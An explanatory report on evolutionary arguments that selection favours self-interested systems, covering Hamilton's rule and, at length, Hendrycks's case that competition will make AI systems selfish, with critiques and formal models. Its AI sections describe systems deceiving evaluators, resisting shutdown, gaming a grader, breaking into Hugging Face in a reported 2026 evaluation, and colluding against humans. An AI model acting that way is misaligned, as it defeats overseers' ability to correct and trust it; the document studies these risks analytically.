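# Does selection favour self-interested and kin-favouring systems? The argument, its application to AI, and its limits

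## Natural selection, self-interest and kin

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants leave different numbers of successors. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain how living things came to fit their surroundings, and it also explains why many of them thrive at one another's expense. It is the basis of an old argument that systems that protect themselves or their kin leave more successors than systems that do not, and so gradually replace them. Since 2023, writers on artificial intelligence have applied this argument to AI systems, which developers copy, vary, and keep or drop under competition.

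The conclusion follows only under certain conditions, which biologists have spent decades working out. Selection does not always favour selfishness. Worker ants raise their sisters and leave no offspring, vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, and most cells in a body stop dividing once a wound has healed. Whether the argument applies to machines depends as much on what produces these exceptions as on the general tendency towards selfishness.

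### Conditions for selection

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness. Fitness here means the expected number of successors a variant leaves in its actual environment. Lewontin later reworded the conditions as variation, heredity and differential reproduction, so that the trait must be heritable, rather than fitness itself. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a simple case for the change. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects fitness by then.

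This list does not include genes or life. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and held that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through chromosomes or culture. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

His most striking example uses RNA molecules instead of organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, some of which replicated faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant type 2.0 minutes, so if they started in equal numbers, the resistant type would outnumber the original by more than a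 thousand to one within 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the variant had no advantage, because fitness always depends on the environment.

The generality of the conditions is what allows Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, to argue that AI systems meet them.

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Take a variant that makes up 1% of a large population and leaves 10% more successors per generation than its rival. The ratio of the variant to its rival starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after *t* generations it is

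(1/99) × 1.1<sup>*t*</sup>.

For the variant to reach 99% of the population, this ratio must reach 99, so 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> must reach 9,801. That takes about 97 generations. The variant spreads slowly at first and is still below 10% after 25 generations, but it passes one half at generation 49 and 90% before generation 75. With an advantage of only 1%, it still reaches 99%, but takes about 924 generations. Real advantages can be far larger. Lewontin reports that in evening primroses, pollen carrying one form of a gene beats pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. He calculated that the losing form would become ten times rarer in only 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the process.

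The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant. If a variant does well only while it is rare, the population can settle at a mixture and the rival never disappears. The calculation also leaves out luck, which can eliminate a good variant when there are few copies of it. And it measures time in generations, as if everyone reproduced at once, so it misses that reproducing faster is also a form of fitness. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into exactly two offspring, one type every day and the other every two days. No individual leaves more offspring than any other, but after ten days a single founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slow type has 32.

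Lewontin adds that the theory does not require faithful copying. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. He also says that biologists have no theoretical use for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection. A farmer who breeds only from the calmest cattle creates a difference in reproduction just as a drought does. Lewontin's conditions can therefore be met whoever or whatever does the selecting, though the traits that spread depend heavily on the selector.

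### What "selfish" means

In the evolutionary sense, a trait is selfish if it raises its bearer's own reproduction, or that of its lineage, at others' expense. A lineage is a line of systems linked by descent or copying and sharing heritable traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines an organism's behaviour as altruistic when it benefits others at a cost to the organism itself, with cost and benefit both measured in expected offspring. Neither definition depends on motives. A sterile worker ant is an extreme case of altruism, though it presumably intends nothing. Hendrycks gives a selfish example, that of lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rival males. The mothers then become ready to mate sooner, and the killers leave more cubs of their own. This behaviour can spread without any lion planning to increase its fitness.

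The word "selfish" owes much of its popularity to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The review *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) describes this view as distinguishing replicators, usually genes, which make faithful copies of themselves, from vehicles, usually organisms, which interact with the environment. Organisms last for one generation, whereas genes pass from parent to offspring, so on this view competition among genes is what adds up over time. Biologists often talk about what a gene is "trying" to do, but, as *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (2022) explains, they don't mean it literally. Calling a gene selfish means that its effects have tended to leave more copies of it.

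The gene's-eye view also makes it easier to see that a trait can spread at one level while doing harm at another. Some chromosomes get into more than their fair share of sperm or eggs, even when they damage the animal that carries them. Lewontin discusses a gene in mice that is under selection at three levels at once. It gains during sperm production, loses because males with two copies are sterile or die, and loses again when all the males in a small population have two copies and the population goes extinct. Cancer is a more familiar example, in which a line of cells escapes the body's controls and crowds out its neighbours. Calling a trait selfish therefore requires saying which unit it benefits, whether a gene, a cell, an organism or a group.

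### Hamilton's rule

Vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator. The call warns the others but draws attention to the caller, so a monkey that kept quiet and listened to the others would seem to do better. Why has selection not produced silent monkeys?

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the most influential answer in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963). He argued that whether a gene for helping spreads depends on the benefit to the gene, not to the helper. The gene spreads if the help adds offspring among whom the gene is more common than in the population as a whole.

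That criterion leads to a formula in a few steps. To keep the counting simple, take organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose a variant G makes its bearer give up *c* offspring so that another individual gains *b*, and let *p* be G's present share of the population. A recipient chosen at random carries G with probability *p*. A relative carries it with a higher probability. With probability *r* it has inherited the same copy from a shared ancestor, and otherwise it is like anyone else, so its chance of carrying G is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. The helpful act then adds *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* copies of G, and it adds *b* − *c* individuals in all. G's share rises if the first number is greater than *p* times the second:

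*b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* > *p*(*b* − *c*).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

*rb* > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping when relatedness times the recipient's benefit exceeds the helper's cost. Relatedness, *r*, is how much more likely the recipient is than an average competitor to carry the helper's heritable trait. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The share *p* does not appear in the condition, so in this simple model the condition is the same whether G is rare or common.

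If the help costs one offspring and brings the recipient three, the helping trait spreads when the recipient is a full sibling, because 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1. It does not spread when the recipient is a first cousin, because 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The benefit to a cousin would have to exceed eight offspring. The population gains two offspring in both cases, so selection of this kind removes help to a cousin even though it would be good for the group as a whole. In Hamilton's own illustration, an animal acting on the principle would give up its life to save more than two brothers, but not for fewer.

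The same arithmetic limits selfishness. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) pointed out that a gene for taking from a relative spreads only if the taker gains at least a fraction *r* of what the relative loses. If an animal deprives its full sibling of three offspring, it must gain at least 1.5 for the gene to spread. The companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964), introduced the term "inclusive fitness" for an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Organisms should come to behave as if they were trying to maximise it.

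Selection for helping relatives is called kin selection, and it does not require an animal to know who its relatives are. If relatives live close together, an animal can favour them by helping whoever is nearby. Most birds feed whatever is in the nest, which cuckoos exploit. Recognition tends to appear where mistakes become likely. Hamilton cites observations of herring gulls, which accept strange chicks for two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, at about the age when chicks start to wander between nests. Noddies, a kind of tern that nests in trees, never learn to tell their own young apart, whereas sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within four days.

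Field evidence mostly supports kin selection. In several bird species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "helpers" are much more likely to assist relatives than unrelated breeding pairs. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) reports that feeding other birds' young reduces helpers' survival. It also notes that there are few direct tests of Hamilton's rule, especially in vertebrates that breed cooperatively. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) describes a test using evolving robots instead of animals. The robots' artificial genes broke several of the assumptions behind the rule's usual derivation, but the original rule still made accurate predictions.

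Researchers disagree about how general the rule is. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) quotes one side as saying that it almost never holds and the other as saying that it is as general as natural selection itself. They agree on the case worked through above, in which costs and benefits simply add up. The disagreement concerns cases where costs and benefits interact, for instance when one helper achieves nothing but two achieve a great deal. A version of the rule can always be made to fit such data, but its *b* and *c* may then change with the make-up of the population, so they no longer measure a fixed benefit or cost. Van Veelen proposes a family of more detailed rules that includes the classical one as a special case. For this report, the simple rule is a sound guide to the direction of selection in simple interactions, but a poor basis for precise forecasts in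 complicated ones.

Relatedness in Hamilton's sense depends on whether help goes disproportionately to carriers of the trait, and family ties are only one reason it might. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) mentions "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which a gene gives its bearers a visible mark and a tendency to help others with the same mark. Hamilton had already considered this possibility and conceded that it might sound improbable, because a single stretch of genes would have to produce the mark, the ability to see it and the helping response. Clones have an *r* of 1, barring mutation, which is why the question of kinship also arises for exact copies of software.

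### Cooperation without kinship

Some helpful behaviour needs no special explanation. An animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk and, incidentally, that of the other members. Such behaviour spreads because it benefits the individual, and it can also benefit other species. Helpful behaviour is harder to explain when a selfish individual does better than its helpful partner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either helps the other or does not. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish players get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish player gets 20 and the altruist gets 0. If pairs form at random, the selfish type always has higher average fitness and eventually takes over, although everyone then gets 5 instead of the 11 they could have had. If players always pair with their own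 type, altruists get 11 and selfish players get 5, so altruists take over instead.

Reciprocity can change the outcome when the same players meet repeatedly. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to return the favour. The best-known reciprocal strategy is Tit-for-Tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two Tit-for-Tat players earn 110 each. A player that never helps earns 20 from a Tit-for-Tat partner in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, 65 in total. But a lone Tit-for-Tat player among players that never help earns 45, while they earn 50 from one another. With these payoffs, Tit-for-Tat does better than never helping only when more than one partner in ten plays it. The players must also be able to recognise each other, and each must have something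 the other needs. Well-documented animal cases are scarce. Vampire bats, which die after a few days without food, are among the better examples. They tend to share blood with close associates and with bats that have recently fed them.

Group structure can also protect altruists, a possibility Darwin raised for human tribes. For example, one group of 100 might contain 80 altruists and another group of 100 only 20. In the first group, altruists leave 2 offspring each and selfish members leave 2.2. In the second, they leave 1 and 1.2. The altruists' share falls within each group, but across the two groups together it rises from 50% to about 56%, because the group with more altruists grows faster. If the groups stay separate, however, selfish members keep gaining within each one until no altruists are left, a weakness Dawkins called "subversion from within". Hamilton raised this objection against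 an early model by J. B. S. Haldane, and thought the only solution was for the groups to break up from time to time and re-form so that altruists are again concentrated in some of them. Here too, altruism survives because help goes mainly to helpers, and most theorists now regard modern versions of group selection as mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases.

Enforcement can remove the advantage of selfish behaviour without relying on goodwill, because others detect and punish cheating or prevent it. In the genome, for example, a gene that spreads by distorting reproduction at the organism's expense creates an advantage for any other gene that suppresses it. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this contest and found that the more a selfish gene harms the individual, the more likely suppression becomes and the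 faster it spreads. The majority of the genome generally prevails over small "cabals" of selfish genes. Enforcement can also come from outside the population. Lewontin described radiation and chemotherapy as ways of lowering the relative fitness of cancer cells. In either case, the enforcer must be able to tell offenders from the rest and suppress them before they take over.

### Selection and instrumental convergence

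A different argument leads to a similar conclusion about AI, and people often confuse the two. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would tend to protect itself whatever its goal, because it could not pursue that goal once switched off. The general idea, now known as instrumental convergence, is that certain means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any end.

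This argument requires only a system that plans, so it could apply to a single machine on its first day, with no ancestors, rivals or copies. Selection requires a population, heritable differences and enough generations for those differences to affect which variants become common. It does not require planning, as the evolution of RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes shows. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) accordingly lists the two under separate headings. It places evolutionary pressure with the risks of competition between companies and states, and the possibility that an AI system may find it "instrumentally rational" to seek power with the risks of losing control of the system.

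The two arguments also make different predictions. A planner protects itself only as far as this serves its goal, and would accept being replaced by a successor that pursued the same goal better. Under selection, a tendency to survive can spread even if it serves none of the system's goals, and a tendency to help relatives can spread even if the system itself does not survive as a result. Ending competition between AI systems would remove selection pressure but would not change a lone planner's reasons for protecting itself. A developer might also build a system with no tendency to protect itself and still find that tendency in its distant successors, if variants that had it were more likely to be copied.

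Selection and instrumental reasoning can reinforce each other. Hendrycks's evolutionary argument includes an instrumental reason for self-preservation. He expects many AI agents to develop it because their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function. But the two mechanisms require different evidence. An AI system that resists being switched off in a test may be reasoning instrumentally. The resistance would be evidence of selection only if it were heritable and affected which systems developers, users or the systems themselves go on to copy.

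## The argument that competition will make AI systems selfish

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in a 2023 Guardian film that drew on conversations from 2016 to 2019. He said that if people do not program it correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* opens with this remark and disputes the reasoning behind it.

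Sutskever gave a conclusion without much of an argument. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, supplied the argument in 2023. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in limited circumstances, and AI development does not provide them.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people would otherwise use to keep AI systems safe.
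3. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here has its evolutionary meaning. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks explains it as "egoistic+nepotistic", so a system that sacrificed itself to save its own copies would still count as selfish.

The argument holds even if nobody makes a coding mistake and many developers succeed in building unselfish systems. Others will build less scrupulous ones, and if those win more business, they will end up with most of the influence. Hendrycks contrasts this with an older picture of AI risk, in which one machine ruins everything else by pursuing a single goal, such as making paperclips. He thinks a system with such a senseless obsession would do badly against rivals that lacked it. He expects AI systems to push humans aside gradually, much as an invasive species would.

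### Variation, retention and fitness in AI

Hendrycks considers each of Lewontin's three conditions. The condition of variation would not be met if one developer supplied the whole world. In his example, a laboratory with trustworthy researchers discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. He finds this very unlikely because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI and will adapt it accordingly. Many systems can also work in parallel, and a group of differing models usually predicts more accurately than any one of them.

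The second condition is heredity, which he calls retention. It requires only that each version resemble the one before. Copying or modifying a model meets this condition. So does training a new one from scratch, because the company will reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. Systems can also imitate one another. He thinks rapid progress does not prevent retention, since a large change over a year consists of many small ones. Retention is less certain if AI systems come to design their own successors. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that such a successor might have little in common with its parent.

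An AI system's fitness is how widely it spreads. Web browsers show how a software design can spread. Microsoft used its dominant position to keep people on Internet Explorer, but they left it for faster and safer browsers. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through its main rival. Hendrycks lists traits that could spread an AI design in the same way, including being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence and resources. Operators are likely to keep a system longer if they have built their daily work around it than if they can easily do without it.

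He also sees a trend towards less transparent AI systems. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but nobody could find the reasons for its moves in a list of rules. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned or foreseen. Developers accepted the loss of transparency each time because the newer method performed better. This is fair evidence that competition can lead developers to give up a safety property, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, since an opaque system may still do what its users want.

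Because the three conditions are so easy to meet, Hendrycks regards the existence of selection as settled and only its intensity as open. He argues that selection will be intense if there are many differing systems, if they adapt quickly, and if companies or states compete hard. Speed could make a large difference. The 97 generations that a variant with a 10% advantage needed to take over a population would last more than 2,400 years at 25 years per human generation. If developers replaced their systems every month, the same spread would take about eight years, and with daily replacement it would take a little over three months. Hendrycks imagines generations that last minutes or less. But faster replacement doesn't help a trait spread if the trait has no effect on which versions survive.

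### How firms and armed forces could hand over decisions

Hendrycks tells a story, which he labels as speculative, to show how people could lose control of the process. It begins with AI systems that help with emails, advertising and programming. They become cheaper and more capable, and firms adapt them to their own needs, giving each system a goal and some limits. Most firms tell their systems not to break the law, but some less responsible firms say only "don't get caught breaking the law". As a result, the AI systems vary in how scrupulous they are.

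Firms then supervise their systems less. A firm checks its advertising system carefully at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and stops paying people to check. After the system has followed detailed instructions well for a year, the firm just tells it to devise a new campaign based on past successes. The system needs wider powers for open-ended tasks, so the firm gives it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and authority to hire and dismiss staff. A rival that keeps people in charge of these things has higher costs and moves more slowly, so it has to do the same or lose its market.

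Armed forces face the same pressure with higher stakes. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders believe that giving their weapons systems more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they hold back and the enemy does not. If they see defeat as the end of their country, they may well accept the risk. If the enemy's commanders reason the same way, both sides make a catastrophe more likely, though neither wants one.

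At this point scruples become a disadvantage, because a system that can break the law does better than a law-abiding one whenever it can do so undetected. Systems that mislead their overseers or gather resources benefit similarly. Some persuade their operators that an easily reached off-switch makes the systems less reliable. Others embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, or win enough human sympathy to obtain legal rights. Finally, AI systems take over the development of new AI systems, and humans lose their influence over the traits of the next generation.

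The early steps extend what companies already do. The later ones depend on no scandal, lawsuit or regulator interrupting the process, but an owner whose system emptied a bank account or broke the law would have a strong reason to bring the checks back. The firm's reasoning does have a real weak point, because a year without corrections shows how the system behaves on tasks that somebody inspected but gives little evidence of how it will behave with wider powers and nobody looking.

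### Why human cooperation may not extend to AI

People are often kind to strangers, and cooperation has made humans very successful. AI systems might turn out to be kind and cooperative too. Hendrycks replies that the mechanisms behind human cooperation mostly depend on conditions that would not hold between humans and much more capable machines.

Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems about as capable as people might find it worthwhile to cooperate with them, but argues that far more capable systems would gain as little from humans as humans gain from ravens. He makes the same point about trade in his slides. This needs qualifying, because a party that is worse at everything can still trade to mutual benefit if its relative costs differ, which economists call comparative advantage. But comparative advantage does not guarantee the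 weaker party enough to live on, or prevent the stronger party from taking what it wants.

Kin selection is even less likely to make AI systems help humans. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that nobody would want to be treated as people treat cows. He reverses Hamilton's rule, saying that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. The error does not affect his conclusion, because humans do not carry the heritable traits of AI systems. Relatedness is therefore close to zero, and the correct rule favours no costly help.

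Group selection would protect humans only if groups that included them did better than all-AI groups. That may be true at first, but he argues that human members would hold a group back once AI systems outperform people at every kind of thinking.

Hendrycks argues that greater intelligence would bring greater morality only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AI systems that knew them acted on them. He doubts that anyone should stake the future on all three being true. A utilitarian system, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might decide that digital minds could make better use of the space and energy that humans use. A system that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them but still do nothing for their welfare.

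The same mechanisms could work well among AI systems. The systems could return one another's favours, and kin selection would push them towards helping systems like themselves. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards outsiders. Cooperation among AI systems could therefore leave humans worse off than if every system acted alone, because humans would face a united group that excluded them.

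This argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will become capable enough to do without people. As long as they need people to supply electricity, hardware, money or permission, people have something to offer in return. The claim that reciprocity will fail is therefore about a later stage of development, and Hendrycks's own account allows for an earlier period in which cooperation is beneficial.

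### The proposed remedies

Hendrycks finds more promise in incentives, something like a conscience, and institutions that restrain bullies. He expects each to fail sometimes, so he recommends using several at once to make up for one another's failures.

Incentives come from the objectives that developers use in training, which often reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle the same three targets endlessly, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, to avoid committing an AI system to one flawed idea of what is good. Someone who thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be correct would give it 40% of the delegates.

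Better objectives would still not remove systems that behave well only when observed. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because people with those tendencies restrain themselves when they might get caught. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the system. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions before the system takes them. Another is a set of tools for inspecting neural networks for hidden plans. He warns that even a strict honesty requirement might fail if selection favoured systems that believed their harmful plans were safe.

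Hendrycks's institutional proposal draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together to restrain would-be tyrants. Hendrycks imagines a "Leviathan" of cooperating AI systems and humans that would restrain any AI system trying to seize power. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if its AI members colluded against humans. He also calls for regulation modelled on aviation's and for international treaties.

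The paper ends with three recommendations: to support safety research, to avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and to have companies and nations cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. Hendrycks opposes early rights because they would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. He also advises against building systems that can suffer or would deserve rights. Only the last recommendation addresses the cause of the problem, since the second premise fails without competition. It is also the hardest to carry out because, on his account, the firms and states that would have to hold back would fall behind their competitors if they did.

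### Is selection for usefulness selection for selfishness?

Both premises are hedged, so the conclusion is less certain than either. If someone thinks natural selection is 70% likely to dominate AI development, and 70% likely to favour selfish systems if it does, the premises together support the conclusion with a probability of only 49%. The paper mostly keeps its hedges, using "tends to", "may" and "likely". The slides make the stronger claim that advanced AI systems "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate".

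The second premise is mainly an empirical claim about who decides which systems get copied, what those people know and how hard they are competing. A licensing regime could make the premise less true, and an arms race could make it truer than it was in 2023. Boudry and Friederich also dispute whether selection by paying customers is natural selection in the relevant sense.

The first premise is harder to test. Its "tends to" describes what happened among organisms, most of which nobody selected for their usefulness to someone else. That tendency supports a forecast about AI only if AI systems resemble those organisms in the relevant ways. Hendrycks argues that AI systems would have little evolutionary reason to return human favours or treat humans as kin, which addresses part of this gap. But his argument does not show that people will stop copying the systems that treat them well.

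Another difficulty is that Hendrycks defines "selfish" broadly. He counts an AI system as behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a worker without a job, even if it has no idea what a human being is. He also includes technology that makes its users addicted and systems that help people build better but less transparent successors. This definition makes it easy to accept that competition will make AI systems selfish, because ordinary commercial success often leaves someone worse off. But that conclusion doesn't imply that AI systems will deceive their owners or resist being switched off. Claims about these alarming forms of selfishness need separate evidence.

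A useful system can spread at the expense of rival systems without harming its users. If families recommend a tutoring program because it is patient with their children, its patience leads to more copies. In the technical sense this trait serves the program's own lineage, but it is also good for the families. Selection for usefulness can harm people in narrower circumstances. Sometimes buyers cannot tell a useful system from one that only seems useful, as with medical or financial advice whose faults take years to appear. A system may also be useful to its owner because it harms somebody else, as a system skilled at fraud would be. And some systems survive, whatever their merits, because they have become too hard to leave.

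These cases also limit the argument about scruples. A system that can cheat has more options than one that cannot, but cheating is not always profitable. Suppose each fraud earns the system's owner 10 units if it succeeds and costs 90 if someone discovers it. Cheating is then profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%, and a system that judges this chance badly will do worse than an honest one. Customers may also avoid any system known to be willing to cheat, so it can lose business even if it never does. Ruthlessness is therefore an advantage where detection is unlikely, penalties are small, and outsiders cannot tell which systems would cheat. Hendrycks expects competition to produce such conditions, and capable systems to become good at recognising them.

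An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents received cybersecurity tasks and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But investigators also found that some agents refused, showed restraint or helped others with no benefit to themselves. Brennan and colleagues note that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour.

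### Tyler Cowen's objection and the models that followed

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the argument needed a formal mathematical model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models and that he could not see why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. He understood Hendrycks to put the probability of doom above 80%.

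Cowen wanted any such model to include how people choose AI systems and how they can motivate them. People copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least in the early days, and few look for ruthlessness in an assistant. They can also offer AI systems something like the contracts employers use to motivate staff whose effort they cannot fully observe. If the systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection. Cowen dismissed some of Hendrycks's anecdotes about bad incentives as freakish or probably false.

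Cowen's first point is strong, and the 2023 paper does not work through it formally. His second is weaker, because a contract motivates an AI system only if the system wants something that humans control, and in Hendrycks's scenario humans lose that control. Cowen limits both points to an early period. A model would have to show how long that period lasts and what people select for during it.

Formal models now exist, including one by Harris that builds in Cowen's first assumption. In it, AI systems design their successors, but humans decide how much computing power each one receives, and hence which lineages grow. Fitness need not rise in this model, because a line of programs can decline to nothing if each designs a slightly worse successor. Fitness climbs to the highest level within reach if it has an upper limit and if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked"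 copy, one that only copies itself. The locked copies preserve each gain while other lines experiment.

But human control does not make the outcome safe. Harris proves that if deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real capability, selection will favour both deception and capability. Suppose that evaluators allocate computing power in proportion to how good a system looks. An honest system has 8 points of real merit, while a rival has 7 and gains another 3 by deception. If their descendants inherit these traits unchanged and the two lines start in equal numbers, the deceptive line outnumbers the honest one by about nine to one after ten generations. People choose the systems that please them, as Cowen expected, but end up with the one that has less real merit. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined task instead of on human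 judgement.

Brennan and colleagues model the conflict between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. All copies in a lineage face the same situation at once, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. If a share *f* of the copies always pursues the task and each successful copy leaves *m* successors, the lineage grows in the long run by an average factor per generation of

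*m* × *f*<sup>0.8</sup> × (1 − *f*)<sup>0.2</sup>.

The factor is largest when *f* is 0.8, at about 0.61*m*. It falls to about 0.39*m* when *f* is 0.99, and a lineage in which every copy pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Selection here favours a lineage that mixes the two behaviours, even though a single copy does best by always choosing the task. That copy would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a copy that follows the winning mixture.

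The exact figures depend on strong assumptions, above all that failure means leaving no successors and that every copy faces the same conditions. More generally, the environment's rewards determine which behaviour spreads. The fittest lineage never breaks a rule if doing so is never rewarded, but if only finished tasks are rewarded, as in a narrow test they might be, selection removes good conduct even if nobody chose selfishness. Brennan and colleagues also find that an agent which gives fixed weights to completing the task and following the rule will break the rule once the task is valuable enough, even where humans never reward the violation. This supports Hendrycks's fear about weak limits when the stakes are high, but not the claim that AI systems generally tend towards selfishness.

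Neither model covers everything Cowen wanted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds a case in which AI systems still depend on human help. Together, the results of Harris and of Brennan and colleagues also pose a practical problem, because an objective task gives a system no human judge to deceive but rewards only what it measures. If the score doesn't include following the rules, making the test harder to fool will not restore good conduct.

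## The argument that long competition removes every goal but survival

Hendrycks's argument is about firms and armies in the coming decades. An older argument covers thousands or millions of years and does not assume that anyone cheats or cuts corners. Art, leisure, kindness and even happiness use resources that a lineage could spend on growth. A rival that spends nothing on them grows slightly faster, and if the contest lasts long enough, that rival wins. Eventually, on this argument, the only goals left are survival and growth, along with whatever serves them.

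The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) showed how this could happen among colonists spreading through space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) described how it could happen in a society of digital minds. The main reply to both is that an agent with other goals can postpone them, grow as fast as anyone else, and use its gains to pursue them once the competition is over. This works only if the competition ends and the goals last until then.

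### The fastest colonists

Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Earlier writers had relied on intuitions about how such societies would behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle much of the galaxy. Hanson thought he could make firmer predictions by analysing competition among the settlers.

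In his model, colonists send out "seeds", which are probes that can build a colony from local materials, to "oases" such as stars. A colony grows for a while and then launches *N* seeds. Only one in *A* survives the journey, so each colony founds on average

*G* = *N* / *A*

new ones. A colony that waits longer can build more seeds. Faster seeds cost more, and more of them are lost on the way. If each generation takes *T* years and carries the lineage a distance *x*, the lineage advances at a speed of *x*/*T*.

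Suppose every colony on the frontier launches a million seeds and one in 500,000 survives, so that *G* is 2. A colony that launched earlier, with half as many seeds, would still replace itself. Its descendants would be fewer, but they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat as long as any frontier colony has seeds to spare. It stops when no frontier colony can go faster without dying out, and each leaves one successor on average. A frontier colony then has nothing left for other purposes. If it set resources aside for music, it would have to slow down or risk leaving no successor.

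Hanson also found that frontier colonists would devote a great deal of resources to making their seeds sturdier. If the dangers of the journey kill all but one plain seed in a trillion, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so it is worth a million plain ones. Doubling that distance again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

These results depend on four conditions. The colonists' values must vary or be able to change, the colonies must be free to act on them, and there must be enough generations for the fastest colonists to take over the frontier. It must also be impossible to enforce a claim to an empty star system, so that the system goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

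Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. Hanson expects those at the frontier to spend little on luxuries and to ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left, though he says they could still find value and happiness in their hard lives. He sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants, but does not present this future as the most likely one.

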